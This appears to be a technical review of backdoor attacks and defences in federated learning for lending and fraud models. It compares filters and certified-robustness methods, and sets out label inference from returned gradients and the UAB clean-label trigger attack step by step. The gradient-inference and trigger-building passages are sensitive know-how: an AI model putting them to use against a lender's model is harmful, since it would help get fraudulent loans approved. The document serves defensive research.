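The papers that introduced the four recent defences below tested them only on images, not on financial or tabular data. Both FAROS and Hammer and Anvil used photographs and handwritten digits, STAR-FL used clothing images and photographs, and FedBAP used two sets of photographs. All four used the CIFAR-10 photographs, but with different models and attacks, so the rows in this table aren't a ranking.

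| Defence | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, with defence | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAROS | 63.7% | 2.7% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| STAR-FL | 77.5% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| FedBAP | 97.9% | 1.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Hammer and Anvil, with FLAME | 99.99% | 13.7% | 84.6% | 74.9% |

FAROS exaggerates the differences between updates before it compares them. It rescales each update and raises the size of every number in it to a power φ, keeping the sign. With φ = 2, for instance, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger number goes from three times the smaller to nine times. The power depends on how much the updates' directions vary in that round, D:

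φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−kD)

Here φ_max is the highest power allowed and k controls how quickly φ falls as D grows. When updates are similar, FAROS uses a high power, which can expose a subtle backdoor. When they vary widely, it uses a power close to 1, which reduces the risk of excluding an honest participant. FAROS then finds a core group of updates that most resemble one another and keeps the updates closest to that group's average. It could still exclude an honest bank with unusual customers.

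FAROS's gain over an earlier filter called Scope is uncertain. In the test shown in the table, Scope allowed 5.1% attack success, while Hu and colleagues report 2.67% for FAROS in their table and 4.67% in their text. They also give two figures for Multi-Krum against a different attack, 26.76% and 46.76%. Both are higher than the 13.88% under plain averaging, so Multi-Krum made the backdoor more effective in that test.

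STAR-FL compares participants with one another and each participant with its own past behaviour. After removing suspicious participants, it adds up the remaining votes on each parameter, counting an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1. If the total is no further from zero than a threshold, usually 3 or 4, the coordinator moves that parameter in the direction opposite to the average update.

Tabassum and Wu tested this with 20 participants, half of whom took part in each round. The rule would need changing for a smaller group. If all five banks changed a parameter, the vote could exceed 3 only if they all agreed, so one dishonest bank could reverse the direction of training on any parameter where the other four agreed. STAR-FL also treats the group with the most similar updates as the suspicious one, so it may have the same difficulty as FoolsGold with a lone attacker.

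FedBAP trains the shared model to ignore possible triggers instead of filtering updates. Partway through training, participants use the model to reconstruct a pattern that resembles a possible trigger. They add this pattern to some of their own records and train on them with the correct labels. The coordinator then averages the updates as usual. It needs only averages for the other steps too, so FedBAP could in principle work with secure aggregation, though Yan and colleagues didn't test this.

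In the same tests, attacks succeeded 88.6% of the time under FLTrust and 93.4% under FLAME. However, when Yan and colleagues increased the share of malicious participants, they set FedBAP to a different strength for each of two more sophisticated attacks. A real coordinator wouldn't know which attack it faced. FedBAP also reconstructs a patch at a particular position in an image. A version for loan records would instead have to find combinations of columns and keep every value valid.

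Hammer and Anvil combines a filter with a repair step. Filters are best at catching updates that differ greatly from the others. A less unusual update may get through, but its backdoor may be weak enough to remove by training the shared model further on clean data. Fenaux and colleagues tested this against an attacker who controlled eight of 20 participants and knew the defence's settings and every honest update. They describe three versions of the defence as undefeated, but they counted an attack as successful only if it worked at least half the time. Attacks worked 13.7% of the time when the filter was FLAME, 26.9% when it was Krum and 35.5% when it was Multi-Metrics.

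A bank would probably want a stricter threshold, because a trigger that gets even 13.7% of fraudulent transfers approved could be profitable if the attacker can keep trying. The repair step also used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. That is less than one participant's share, but a fraud consortium would need clean transaction records with enough confirmed frauds for the model to keep detecting fraud.

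## Certified limits on what a poisoned update can do

A filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's prediction for a particular record stays the same under every attack within stated limits, including untested ones. For example, a lender might have proof that the prediction for one applicant would not have changed if one bank in twenty had altered 5% of its training records by less than a certain amount. The proof doesn't cover attacks outside the limits, which may or may not work.

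### Clipping, noise and a vote

Many of these proofs rely on randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise many times, collects a prediction each time and uses the most common one. A small change by an attacker is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can shift only a small share of the predictions, and a class with a big enough lead remains the most common. Researchers first used this method against inputs altered at decision time. *RAB* (2020) extended it to backdoors by training many classifiers, each on a different noisy version of the training data.

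Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, brought the idea to federated learning, with the noise in the model's parameters instead of the data. (Xie also led the work on DBA.) In each round, the coordinator averages the updates as usual to get a model w. It then shrinks the model if its size exceeds a limit ρ, and adds noise:

w̃ = w / max(1, ‖w‖/ρ) + ε

Each number in ε is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The participants receive w̃ and start the next round from it. This clipping applies to the whole model, unlike the clipping of individual updates, which has no proof of its own. After the last round, the coordinator clips the model once more and makes 1,000 noisy copies of it, each of which votes on every applicant.

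Suppose 800 of 1,000 copies predict that an applicant will repay and 150 predict the next most common outcome. Another 1,000 copies would give slightly different counts, so CRFL allows for an error of 0.059 either way in each share. The true share for "repay" is then at least p_A = 0.741, and the runner-up's is at most p_B = 0.209. If the lead were under about 118 votes, the two ranges would overlap, CRFL would give no prediction, and someone would have to decide the case another way.

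### What the limit depends on

The size of a trigger is the distance between a training record before and after the attacker alters it. If that distance is less than the certified radius, the proof holds. With R attackers who all behave the same way, the formula that Xie and colleagues prove simplifies to:

radius = σ · √(V / 2D) / (R · L · a · γ · k · λ · s)

V measures the lead in the vote and equals −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²). L is a limit on how strongly a change in a record can affect training, and D depends on the number of rounds since the attack. The table explains the other quantities and gives their values from the LOAN experiment. If all 20 participants have equal weight, the applicant with 800 votes has a radius of 0.25. The last column shows how the radius changes when one quantity doubles and the votes stay the same.

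| Quantity | LOAN experiment | Radius if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers, R | 1 | 0.13 |
| Each attacker's weight in the average, a | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Factor by which attackers scale their updates, γ | 10 | 0.13 |
| Poisoned share of each batch, s | 5% | 0.13 |
| Local training steps, k | 143 | 0.13 |
| Local learning rate, λ | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Clipping limit in the attack round, ρ (raises L) | 2.15 | 0.15 |
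| Noise, σ | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A unanimous vote would raise the radius to 0.52, the maximum for any applicant with these settings. More noise makes the votes less decisive, so in practice doubling σ raises the radius by less than the table suggests.

A larger federation lowers each attacker's weight, but an attacker can cancel this by scaling up the poisoned update. With 20 equal participants and a factor of 100, as in the DBA experiment, the radius would fall to 0.025.

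In theory, rounds after the attack increase the certified radius, because each round of clipping and noise blurs the difference between the poisoned model and the one that honest training would have produced. D is the product of the factor 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 over all these rounds, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so as rounds are added D shrinks towards zero and the radius grows without limit. In the LOAN experiment, however, ρ was more than 200 times σ, so each factor was almost exactly 1 and the extra rounds added nothing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the limits of computer arithmetic, but exact arithmetic would give practically the same answer. The extra rounds would matter only with roughly 100 times as much noise.

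The coordinator has to assume values for the number of attackers, the scaling factor and the poisoned share, because it can't observe most of them. The certificate is valid only if the real attack is no stronger than assumed.

### What the radius covers for one applicant

The LOAN experiment rescales every column to run from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a poisoned record from a similar test. The borrower has no accounts that are 120 days overdue and none that were 90 days overdue in the past two years, so both columns contain 0. The attacker raises each to 0.0707, so the trigger's size is √(0.0707² + 0.0707²) = 0.1. If the highest count in one of these columns were 10, the change would equal 0.7 of an overdue account, which no real record could contain.

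A radius of 0.25 covers this trigger and any other change to the attacker's training records that totals less than 0.25, across any combination of columns. For example, if the only column changed is the number of overdue accounts, which runs from 0 to 20, the radius covers a change of fewer than five accounts.

The six-column trigger in the DBA experiment is far outside this limit, because its extreme values move a borrower's record that had zeros in those columns by at least √6, or about 2.45. A trigger can also fall outside the limit without extreme values. With one-hot encoding, changing an applicant from "rents" to "owns outright" alters two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41, which exceeds even the maximum radius of 0.52.

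Another gap in the published radii is that, strictly speaking, they cover only changes to the columns, not to the labels. Xie and colleagues calculated L for records whose labels stay the same, but their attackers also relabelled the poisoned records. They say L can be calculated for changed labels too, but they didn't use such a value in the experiments.

The proof also compares the poisoned model with a clean one on the same record. If an applicant's form carries the trigger, the certificate means that both models classify the form the same way. The trigger may still affect the result, because a clean model can also respond to it, as a clean loan model did to one sub-grade.

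The proof assumes a convex loss function, which logistic regression has and neural networks generally don't. It also assumes that all the attackers send their poisoned updates in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. Xie and colleagues argue that they could extend the proof to repeated attacks by treating each attack in turn, but they didn't test this. The published results therefore don't cover a dishonest bank that poisons every round.

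### CRFL and WPCRA on loan data

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on 10,000 LOAN records, using logistic regression and one attacker who sent a scaled update in round 6. For each trigger size r, they report the certified rate, which is the share of records with a radius of at least r, and certified accuracy, which is the share that also have a correct prediction. They show the LOAN results only as curves. More noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy, and a larger poisoned share or scaling factor gave smaller radii. Longer training raised certified accuracy but not the largest radius.

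Zhou and colleagues later ran CRFL on LOAN again and compared it with their own method, whole-process certifiably robust aggregation (WPCRA). WPCRA first reweights participants much as FoolsGold does, then takes a geometric median using those weights, then clips the model and adds noise as CRFL does. The attackers again sent scaled updates in a single round, with the two-column trigger of size 0.1. The table shows the results with four attackers among 20 participants.

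| Method | Accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | 71.7% | 93.3% | 69.0% | 1.06 |
| CRFL with geometric median | 73.5% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 0.35 or 2.88 |
| Krum | 68.7% | 94.3% | 66.0% | 1.06 |
| WPCRA | 76.8% | 99.7% | 76.1% | 24,000 |

Zhou and colleagues report the radii as logarithms, which are converted here. The second row has two values because the logarithm is positive in one of their tables and negative in another, although the other certified results are the same in both. They average certified rates and certified accuracies over trigger sizes from zero to each method's largest radius, so the rows cover different ranges.

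At this noise level, the certificate lowered accuracy only modestly, from 75.1% with the geometric median alone to 73.5% with CRFL's clipping and noise added. Larger radii reduced accuracy more. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the noise in WPCRA, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.1%. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found a similar trade-off in an independent test of CRFL. Adding enough noise for the radius to cover the whole trigger stopped the F3BA attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

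WPCRA's radius of 24,000 is too large to be a meaningful distance between loan records, since two valid records with 90 columns that each run from 0 to 1 can be at most 9.5 apart. Taken literally, it would mean that the attackers could have changed their records in any way. The radius is so large because the formula divides by the attackers' final weight, which WPCRA had reduced almost to zero. Without the reweighting step, the radius was 0.35.

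The certificate therefore depends on the filter having already suppressed the attackers, and the coordinator doesn't know who they are. The weights also depend on the updates the attackers choose to send. A heavily scaled update is far from the geometric median and loses most of its weight, but an unscaled one might keep much more. The radius was 41,000 when four of ten participants were malicious and only 309 when four of 50 were, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of safety.

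Other figures make the comparison doubtful. Krum excluded every attacker in these tests, so the same formula should give it an unlimited radius, yet Zhou and colleagues list the same radius for it as for CRFL. They also give WPCRA a radius of 24,000 in one table and 3,800 in another for what appears to be the same setting. The claim that WPCRA is more accurate is easier to accept, although it was slightly less accurate than the plain geometric median when four of ten participants were malicious. Zhou and colleagues don't report an attack success rate, so their results don't show how well the backdoor would have worked without a defence.

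### Certificates from 2026

Another kind of certificate limits the number of dishonest participants instead of the size of the trigger. The coordinator divides the participants into groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, assume that a dishonest participant controls its group's vote completely. One attacker can then take a vote from the correct class and give it to another, which reduces the lead by two. With m attackers, the correct class is safe if:

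lead ≥ 2m

(If the coordinator's rule for ties favours the other class, the lead has to be one vote larger.)

If ten banks formed five pairs, a transfer that all five models classified correctly would be safe against two dishonest banks, since the vote would still be at least 3 to 2. A correct 4–1 vote would be safe against one dishonest bank, and a correct 3–2 vote against none. This guarantee covers extreme values, changed categories, false labels, scaled updates and attacks in every round, because it already assumes the attacker controls the whole group.

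But each model learns from only two banks, so it loses much of the benefit of a ten-bank federation. The lead must also be measured in a test where every participant is honest, which a consortium can't confirm.

Nakada and colleagues contribute a method for forming the groups. The coordinator estimates what kind of data each participant holds from its first update, then groups participants with different kinds of data together. In tests on images, this tolerated nearly twice as many attackers as random grouping. Those tests used participants with entirely different classes, as if some banks had only frauds and others only legitimate transfers. Real banks have both, so they may gain less. The coordinator also has to see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation for that step.

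Unlike CRFL, two other certificates cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger at decision time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how to combine a guarantee for training with a separate one for prediction, drawing on differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of altered training records, the change to each record, the change to its label and the change to the record at decision time.

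Rose and Oprea train up to 10,000 models, each on a small random sample of the data with added noise. Most samples contain few poisoned records, so the method can give some protection no matter how much the attacker changes those records. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, more than 45% of predictions were correct and certified against a backdoor in 2% of the training records. *RAB* could certify none at that level. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes, so it could suit a model that separates fraudulent from legitimate payments.

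Both papers tested their methods on images, using pooled training data. Their limits could cover an attack by a fraud analyst who can edit a few case records, but not one by an engineer who controls a bank's updates. When label changes were included, the certificates for images of the digits 1 and 7 covered changes to at most 3.5% of the training records, while one bank in a consortium of ten equal members holds 10% of the records.

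## How a data partner without labels can infer them

The payments firm has no labels, unlike a dishonest bank in horizontal training. It has to work out the labels of at least a few customers before it can train the lender's model to approve applicants who carry a trigger. It infers them mainly from the gradient that the lender returns for every customer during training.

### The label inside the gradient

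Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, derived the leak for models with two classes. The lender's top model computes a score z and turns it into a predicted probability of default, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The label y is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. The usual loss for such a task, binary cross-entropy, is:

ℓ = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

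The chain rule gives the effect of the score on the loss. The two slopes are ∂ℓ/∂p = (p − y) / (p(1 − p)) and ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p). When they are multiplied, p(1 − p) cancels out:

∂ℓ/∂z = p − y

One more step gives the gradient that the payments firm receives for its embedding e_P:

g = ∂ℓ/∂e_P = (p − y) · ∂z/∂e_P

The last factor measures how strongly the score responds to each number in the embedding. It depends on the top model and doesn't contain the label. Li and colleagues found that its size was similar for both classes, so differences in the size of g come mostly from p − y.

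In the sample of loans from Zhongyuan Bank that Chen and colleagues used, 1,683 of 10,000 borrowers defaulted, or about 17%. Early in training, a model may have learned this overall rate but not how to tell borrowers apart, so it gives everyone p = 0.17. For a defaulter, p − y is then −0.83, and for anyone else it is +0.17. If the embedding has two numbers and the score responds to them by 2 and −1, the payments firm receives:

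- for a defaulter, −0.83 × (2, −1) = (−1.66, 0.83)
- for a borrower who repaid, 0.17 × (2, −1) = (0.34, −0.17)

The defaulter's gradient is 4.9 times as large as the non-defaulter's and points in the opposite direction. The firm knows neither p nor the top model, but it can sort customers by gradient size and expect to find defaulters at the top of the list.

Chen and colleagues infer labels within each training batch. They treat the customers with the largest gradients as probable defaulters or those with the smallest as probable repayers, depending on which class the attack needs. A batch of 256 would contain about 43 defaulters, so a firm that needs only a few can ignore the uncertain cases with mid-sized gradients.

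The difference in size comes from class imbalance. In the LendingClub sample from the same study, 7% of borrowers defaulted, so the early values would be 0.93 and 0.07, a ratio of about 13. If half the borrowers had defaulted, both values would be 0.5 and only the direction would differ.

### Why the signal changes during training

An untrained model might give every customer a probability near 0.5, so the gradients start at similar sizes. The sizes diverge once the model learns that default is rare. As the model becomes more accurate, p moves towards y for both groups and all the gradients shrink. The table continues the example with a 17% default rate.

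| Stage of training | Average p, defaulters | Average p, others | Average size of p − y, defaulters | Average size of p − y, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knows only the overall rate | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Partly trained | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

After the first row, the ratio stays at about 4.9. This holds whenever the model's average prediction equals the true default rate, because the errors on the 17 defaulters in every 100 customers then have the same total as the errors on the other 83. But individual defaulters become harder to identify. The returned value is 0.60 for a borrower who repaid despite a prediction of 0.60, but only 0.10 for a defaulter with a prediction of 0.90. Late in training, a large gradient therefore marks a customer whose outcome the model predicted poorly, whether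 or not that customer defaulted.

Published results differ on whether the leak fades. *ExPLoit* (2021) reports that sorting by size became more accurate in later rounds on Criteo, a dataset of responses to online ads. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues report that gradients from different classes differ most at the start and then become more alike. They used image datasets with 10 or 43 classes, and models learn to classify some of these datasets almost perfectly. Predicting credit default is more like the advertising task because it has two classes of unequal size and remains hard, so its leak would probably last longer.

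### Direction, known labels and clusters

Because p − y is negative for every defaulter and positive for everyone else, a gradient's direction can reveal the label even when its size doesn't. The cosine similarity between two customers' gradients is positive if they are in the same class and negative if they aren't. This holds only if the top model responds to different customers in broadly similar ways, which Li and colleagues observed throughout training. The payments firm can compare one customer's gradient with all the others. If more than half the similarities are positive, the customer belongs to the larger class, which in lending is almost certainly the borrowers who repaid.

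In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the top model had a single linear layer, so a given change in the embedding changed the layer's output by the same amount for every customer. The gradient's direction alone should therefore separate the two classes perfectly, although their attack used only its size.

A partner that knows one customer's label can use that customer's gradient as a reference. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes the attacker knows one record from the target class. For a few customers in each batch, the attacker sends the known customer's features in place of the real ones, which makes the gradients easier to compare. The paper tests this only on images and text. Its derivation for a one-layer top model leaves out the predicted probabilities. The full gradient is Σ_c (p_c − y_c) W_c, where p_c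 is the predicted probability of class c, y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and W_c holds the weights for class c. The paper's conclusion that gradients from the same class tend to be similar still holds.

With a few more known labels, the partner can use model completion. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced this attack. The partner adds an output layer to its bottom model and trains the combined model on the customers whose labels it knows. According to *LADSG* (2025), earlier work used about 0.08% of the training labels, which would be about seven of the 9,000 Zhongyuan training records. In an active version, the partner also enlarges its training steps so that its bottom model learns more about the labels.

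Embeddings may also form clusters that match the classes. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) use one customer with a known label from each class to match the clusters to the classes. This could fail in lending if customers' spending varies more with age or region than with whether they repay.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that attacks based on embeddings work mainly where the labels match natural groups in the data. They gave image models new tasks, such as sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and report that the accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7%. But they rescale results by the accuracy of random guessing, so a perfect attack on a two-class task would score only 20%. By their formula, 18.7% means that the attacker labelled about 93% of the digits correctly, almost the same as before. The experiment therefore doesn't support their argument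 for two-class tasks such as predicting default.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Most of these methods have been tested only a little on financial records. The table gives results for tabular data. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the only figures for credit.

| Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising (Criteo) | Gradient size (Li and colleagues) | AUC above 0.9 |
| Advertising (Criteo) | Gradient direction, one known example (Li and colleagues) | AUC of 1 |
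| Advertising (Criteo) | Clusters, one known example per class (Liu, Lou and colleagues) | 65% accuracy |
| Breast cancer | Clusters and first gradients (Jiang and colleagues) | 91.5–96.5% accuracy |
| Give-me-some-credit | Clusters and first gradients (Jiang and colleagues) | 81.2–94.0% accuracy |

The results for size and direction, which come from the first 500 training steps, are the most convincing because always guessing the larger class doesn't raise an attacker's AUC. The 65% could be worse than guessing "no response" for every person, since Criteo is also imbalanced.

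Jiang and colleagues' attack needs no known labels. The partner sorts its customers into two clusters and tries both ways of assigning the two labels to them. It trains a simulated model on each labeling for one round, then keeps the labeling whose gradients most resemble those from the real training. When the lender has a trainable top model, the method assumes that model's weights all start positive, which a lender could easily avoid.

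The credit data has 150,000 records, and the partner held five of the ten features. Jiang and colleagues put the ratio of the two classes at about 10 to 1, so calling everyone a good borrower would be right about 91% of the time. Their neural networks were slightly more accurate, at 93.6% and 94.0%, and their logistic regressions were less accurate, at 83.9% and 81.2%. These figures are weak evidence that a partner could identify defaulters unless we also know what share of them the attack found. Identifying borrowers who repaid is easier because most of them did.

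### Protecting the returned gradients

The lender can't shuffle the gradients or average them across customers before returning them, because the payments firm needs to match each gradient to the right customer to train its bottom model. Li and colleagues add that ordinary differential privacy doesn't fit the problem, because the firm already knows whose records are in each batch.

Some protocols use encryption so that the partner sees only the average change to its own parameters over a batch. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) reports that a partner could still reconstruct labels with high accuracy. The partner knows its own data for every customer in the batch, so the average gives it information about each customer's p − y.

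Simple changes to the gradients remove only part of the signal. In the example with two-number embeddings, compression that keeps only the largest number in each gradient by absolute value would return (−1.66, 0) and (0.34, 0), which still differ in size and direction. Clipping both gradients to a size of 0.38 would hide the difference in size but leave the directions opposite. It would also reduce what the firm's model learns from defaulters, who are already rare.

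Random noise can hide both, but its structure matters. Li and colleagues tested three kinds:

- Equal noise in every direction worked poorly against the direction attack. On skin cancer images, the attack's AUC was still above 0.9 after they added a large amount.
- Their max_norm method adds noise along each gradient's own line until its expected squared size matches that of the largest gradient in the batch. In the 17% example, this would reverse about 42% of the gradients for borrowers who repaid. The method has no adjustable setting and no proof that it withstands other attacks.
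- Their Marvell method calculates separate noise for each class, concentrated along the line between the two average gradients. It reduced the direction attack's AUC to about 0.6 on the skin cancer images, and a stronger setting brought it to about 0.5.

Marvell uses a mathematical limit on every possible way of scoring a single gradient. If ε measures how far apart the two classes' noisy gradients are (the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, for ε below 4), then:

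attacker's AUC ≤ 1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

With ε = 0.04, for example, no scoring method could exceed an AUC of 0.595. Marvell approximates the gradients with normal distributions, so the real limit may differ. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a partner could combine a customer's gradients from many rounds. Since the noise averages to zero, a partner who averaged a hundred noisy copies of the same gradient could estimate it ten times as precisely as from one copy. Real gradients change between rounds, which would make this harder.

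More noise gave better privacy but a less accurate model. Li and colleagues plot this tradeoff using test loss and test AUC. For the same loss of accuracy, Marvell almost always leaked less than equal noise on both the advertising data and the skin cancer images. Li and colleagues didn't test loan data, but Jiang and colleagues did, and found that noise strong enough to noticeably reduce the main model's accuracy still didn't stop their attack. Compression also had little effect on the attack.

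Other defences disguise the labels before the lender calculates the gradients. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) converts them into a larger set of classes, and a confusional autoencoder replaces them with soft fake labels. *LADSG* combines anonymised labels with substitute gradients and a check for anomalies. Jiang and colleagues found that simply swapping the names of the classes protected the breast cancer labels from a partner with no known examples but failed on the imbalanced credit data, where the size of each cluster reveals which one contains the defaulters.

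The lender can also take over some of the partner's layers, so that the partner's embeddings contain less information about the labels. On photographs of house numbers, moving three layers reduced the accuracy of Liu, Xu and colleagues' clustering attack from 73.0% to 20.5%, and the main model was as accurate as before. On handwritten digits, the attack's accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 85.5%. Moving layers also weakens the partner's privacy, because embeddings that have gone through fewer layers reveal more about its customers' purchases. The returned gradients would still contain the factor p − y.

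### What the contract tells the partner

Chen and colleagues assume the partner knows that the task has two classes of unequal size. Jiang and colleagues assume it knows the type of task and the number of classes, and argue that a partner has to be told this to take part. Liu, Lou and colleagues go further and say that partners usually share a few examples of the training data in advance. Zhao and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the partner starts with no knowledge of the task. This is technically possible because the training steps work without that information.

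In a credit consortium, the lender probably couldn't hide the task from a payments firm, because the firm would normally want the contract to state how the lender will use the firm's customer data. Even the phrase "credit risk assessment" would reveal the task. To use gradient size or direction, the firm needs to know only that most borrowers repay, not the exact default rate. According to Jiang and colleagues, the attack in *ExPLoit* does need the class proportions, but a firm might estimate them from the lender's published results.

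The contract may leave out details that matter more. "Default" could mean one missed payment or a written-off loan, and a model with nine loan statuses, like those in LOAN, would not fit Li and colleagues' two-class derivation. The lender may also have balanced the classes before training. If it removed good loans until half the remaining borrowers were defaulters, gradient size would reveal little, and the firm couldn't tell from the size of each group which one had defaulted, so it would need at least one known label. Balancing the Zhongyuan sample this way would discard about two-thirds of the records. The lender would have to remove the loans before matching customers with the firm, because otherwise the firm would know that anyone dropped from the list had repaid.

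Giving defaulters more weight in the loss keeps all the records but doesn't hide the labels. With a weight of 4.9, the model would start by predicting about 0.5 for everyone, and a defaulter's gradient would again be 4.9 times as large as a non-defaulter's.

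## Building a trigger without changing any label

Even after the payments firm has inferred some labels, it can't change them. The lender stores the labels and uses them to calculate the loss. The firm controls only what it supplies under each customer's identifier, so its attack has to be clean-label.

An attacking firm that cannot change labels cannot use the simplest method, which is to put the trigger on defaulters and relabel them as good borrowers. If it puts the trigger on a defaulter who is still labeled "default", the model may learn to associate the trigger with default. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *VILLAIN* that the attacker has to poison customers who already have the target label.

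The firm must also keep the trigger off most other customers' records. Suppose it puts the trigger on 90 of the 9,000 Zhongyuan training records. If it picks the records at random, about 75 of the 90 borrowers will have repaid and 15 will have defaulted. These are the same proportions as among all borrowers, so the trigger gives the model no information about repayment. If all 90 repaid, the trigger predicts repayment perfectly in the training data.

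Even then, the model may not learn to rely on the trigger, because the rest of a good borrower's record already predicts repayment. The published attacks differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### UAB: one calculated trigger for every applicant

Chen and colleagues designed the universal adversarial backdoor (UAB) for two-class tasks such as predicting default. The trigger, δ, is a list of shifts, one for each of the payments firm's columns. It is universal because the firm adds the same shifts to every record. The firm calculates the shifts from the gradients that the lender returns.

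To get loans approved, the firm needs a trigger that makes the model predict that defaulters will repay. It treats the customers with the largest gradients as defaulters, then looks for the δ that maximizes the model's error on them. The firm doesn't need a confirmed example of a good borrower, because there are only two classes and a model that is wrong about a defaulter predicts repayment.

Chen and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels, lightly simplified here:

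max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: (1/M) Σ ℓ(F(x_i + δ; Θ(δ)), 1 − τ)

where Θ(δ) minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(F(x_i + δ; Θ), y_i)

F is the whole joint model and Θ its parameters. The target label τ is 0 for "repaid" and 1 for "default", so 1 − τ is the label the attacker wants to avoid. The upper level raises the loss on the M customers who seem to have that label. The lower level is ordinary training on all N customers with their true labels, except that the firm has added δ to its own columns. ε limits how much any one column can change.

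The levels depend on each other, because the best trigger depends on the model and the model changes as it trains on triggered records. UAB alternates between them during one pass through the training data. For each batch in that pass:

1. The firm adds the current δ, which starts at zero, to all its records and sends the resulting embeddings.
2. The lender calculates the loss with the true labels, updates its models and returns the gradients.
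3. The firm picks out the customers with the largest gradients and uses them to improve δ.
4. The firm updates its bottom model as usual.

In the third step, the firm multiplies each returned gradient by the effect of δ on its own embedding:

∂ℓ/∂δ = (∂ℓ/∂e_P) · (∂e_P/∂δ)

If the model gives a defaulter a default probability of 0.35, p − y is −0.65. Suppose raising one spending column by 1 lowers the default score by 0.5. The slope for that column is then −0.65 × −0.5 = +0.325. Raising the column increases the model's error on this defaulter, so the firm raises that part of δ by a fixed step. Only the sign of the average slope matters, so every column with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount in each batch.

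The step was 0.2 on the Zhongyuan data and 0.08 on LendingClub. With about 36 and 85 batches in a pass, a column could move by at most 7.2 on Zhongyuan and 6.8 on LendingClub. Chen and colleagues set the limit ε at 10, above both maximums, so it could not have had any effect. If the columns were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common for neural networks, shifts of this size would push values far outside the normal range.

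### Results on LendingClub and Zhongyuan

In both tests, the partner held about half the columns (19 of 37 for Zhongyuan and 42 of 83 for LendingClub), and training lasted 100 passes. Chen and colleagues report averages over five runs.

Besides the attack success rate, they measure an attack robustness rate, the share of target-class cases that keep their label when the trigger is present. At decision time, the firm doesn't know which applicants the lender would have approved anyway, so it may add the trigger to some of them. If the trigger led to their refusal, the lender might investigate. But a trigger that sends every record to the target label scores 100% on both measures, so a high robustness rate adds little information when the success rate is also high.

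The table also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted defaulters who actually defaulted with the share of defaulters that the model found. AUC and F1 are for records without the trigger. "Changed labels" refers to a hypothetical attacker who can alter the lender's labels and uses random noise as the trigger in 1% of records.

| Data and target label | Method | Attack success | Robustness of target class | AUC | F1 |
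|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, "repaid" | No attack | 32.2% | 99.96% | 0.962 | 80.4% |
| LendingClub, "repaid" | Changed labels | 85.9% | 99.95% | 0.961 | 79.7% |
| LendingClub, "repaid" | UAB | 99.5% | 100% | 0.963 | 80.6% |
| LendingClub, "default" | No attack | 0.04% | 67.9% | 0.962 | 80.4% |
| LendingClub, "default" | Changed labels | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.961 | 79.9% |
| LendingClub, "default" | UAB | 99.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 80.8% |
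| Zhongyuan, "repaid" | No attack | 66.4% | 93.6% | 0.858 | 40.3% |
| Zhongyuan, "repaid" | Changed labels | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.859 | 42.3% |
| Zhongyuan, "repaid" | UAB | 100% | 100% | 0.857 | 42.6% |
| Zhongyuan, "default" | No attack | 6.5% | 33.6% | 0.858 | 40.3% |
| Zhongyuan, "default" | Changed labels | 96.9% | 98.7% | 0.861 | 43.4% |
| Zhongyuan, "default" | UAB | 89.7% | 99.2% | 0.857 | 42.8% |

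UAB worked about as well as an attack that could change labels, and it didn't reduce the model's ordinary performance. The Zhongyuan result for "repaid" is less impressive than it looks because the untampered model already classified about 111 of the roughly 168 defaulters in the test set as good borrowers. The trigger added the remaining 57. An earlier attack, which replaces the gradients that the partner receives, reached 99.2% in the same test but only 54.0% on LendingClub.

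The untampered Zhongyuan model found only a third of defaulters, so a lender would probably also set a stricter cut-off, refusing applicants at a much lower predicted risk than the experiment's threshold. The published figures don't show how many triggered applicants would pass that cut-off.

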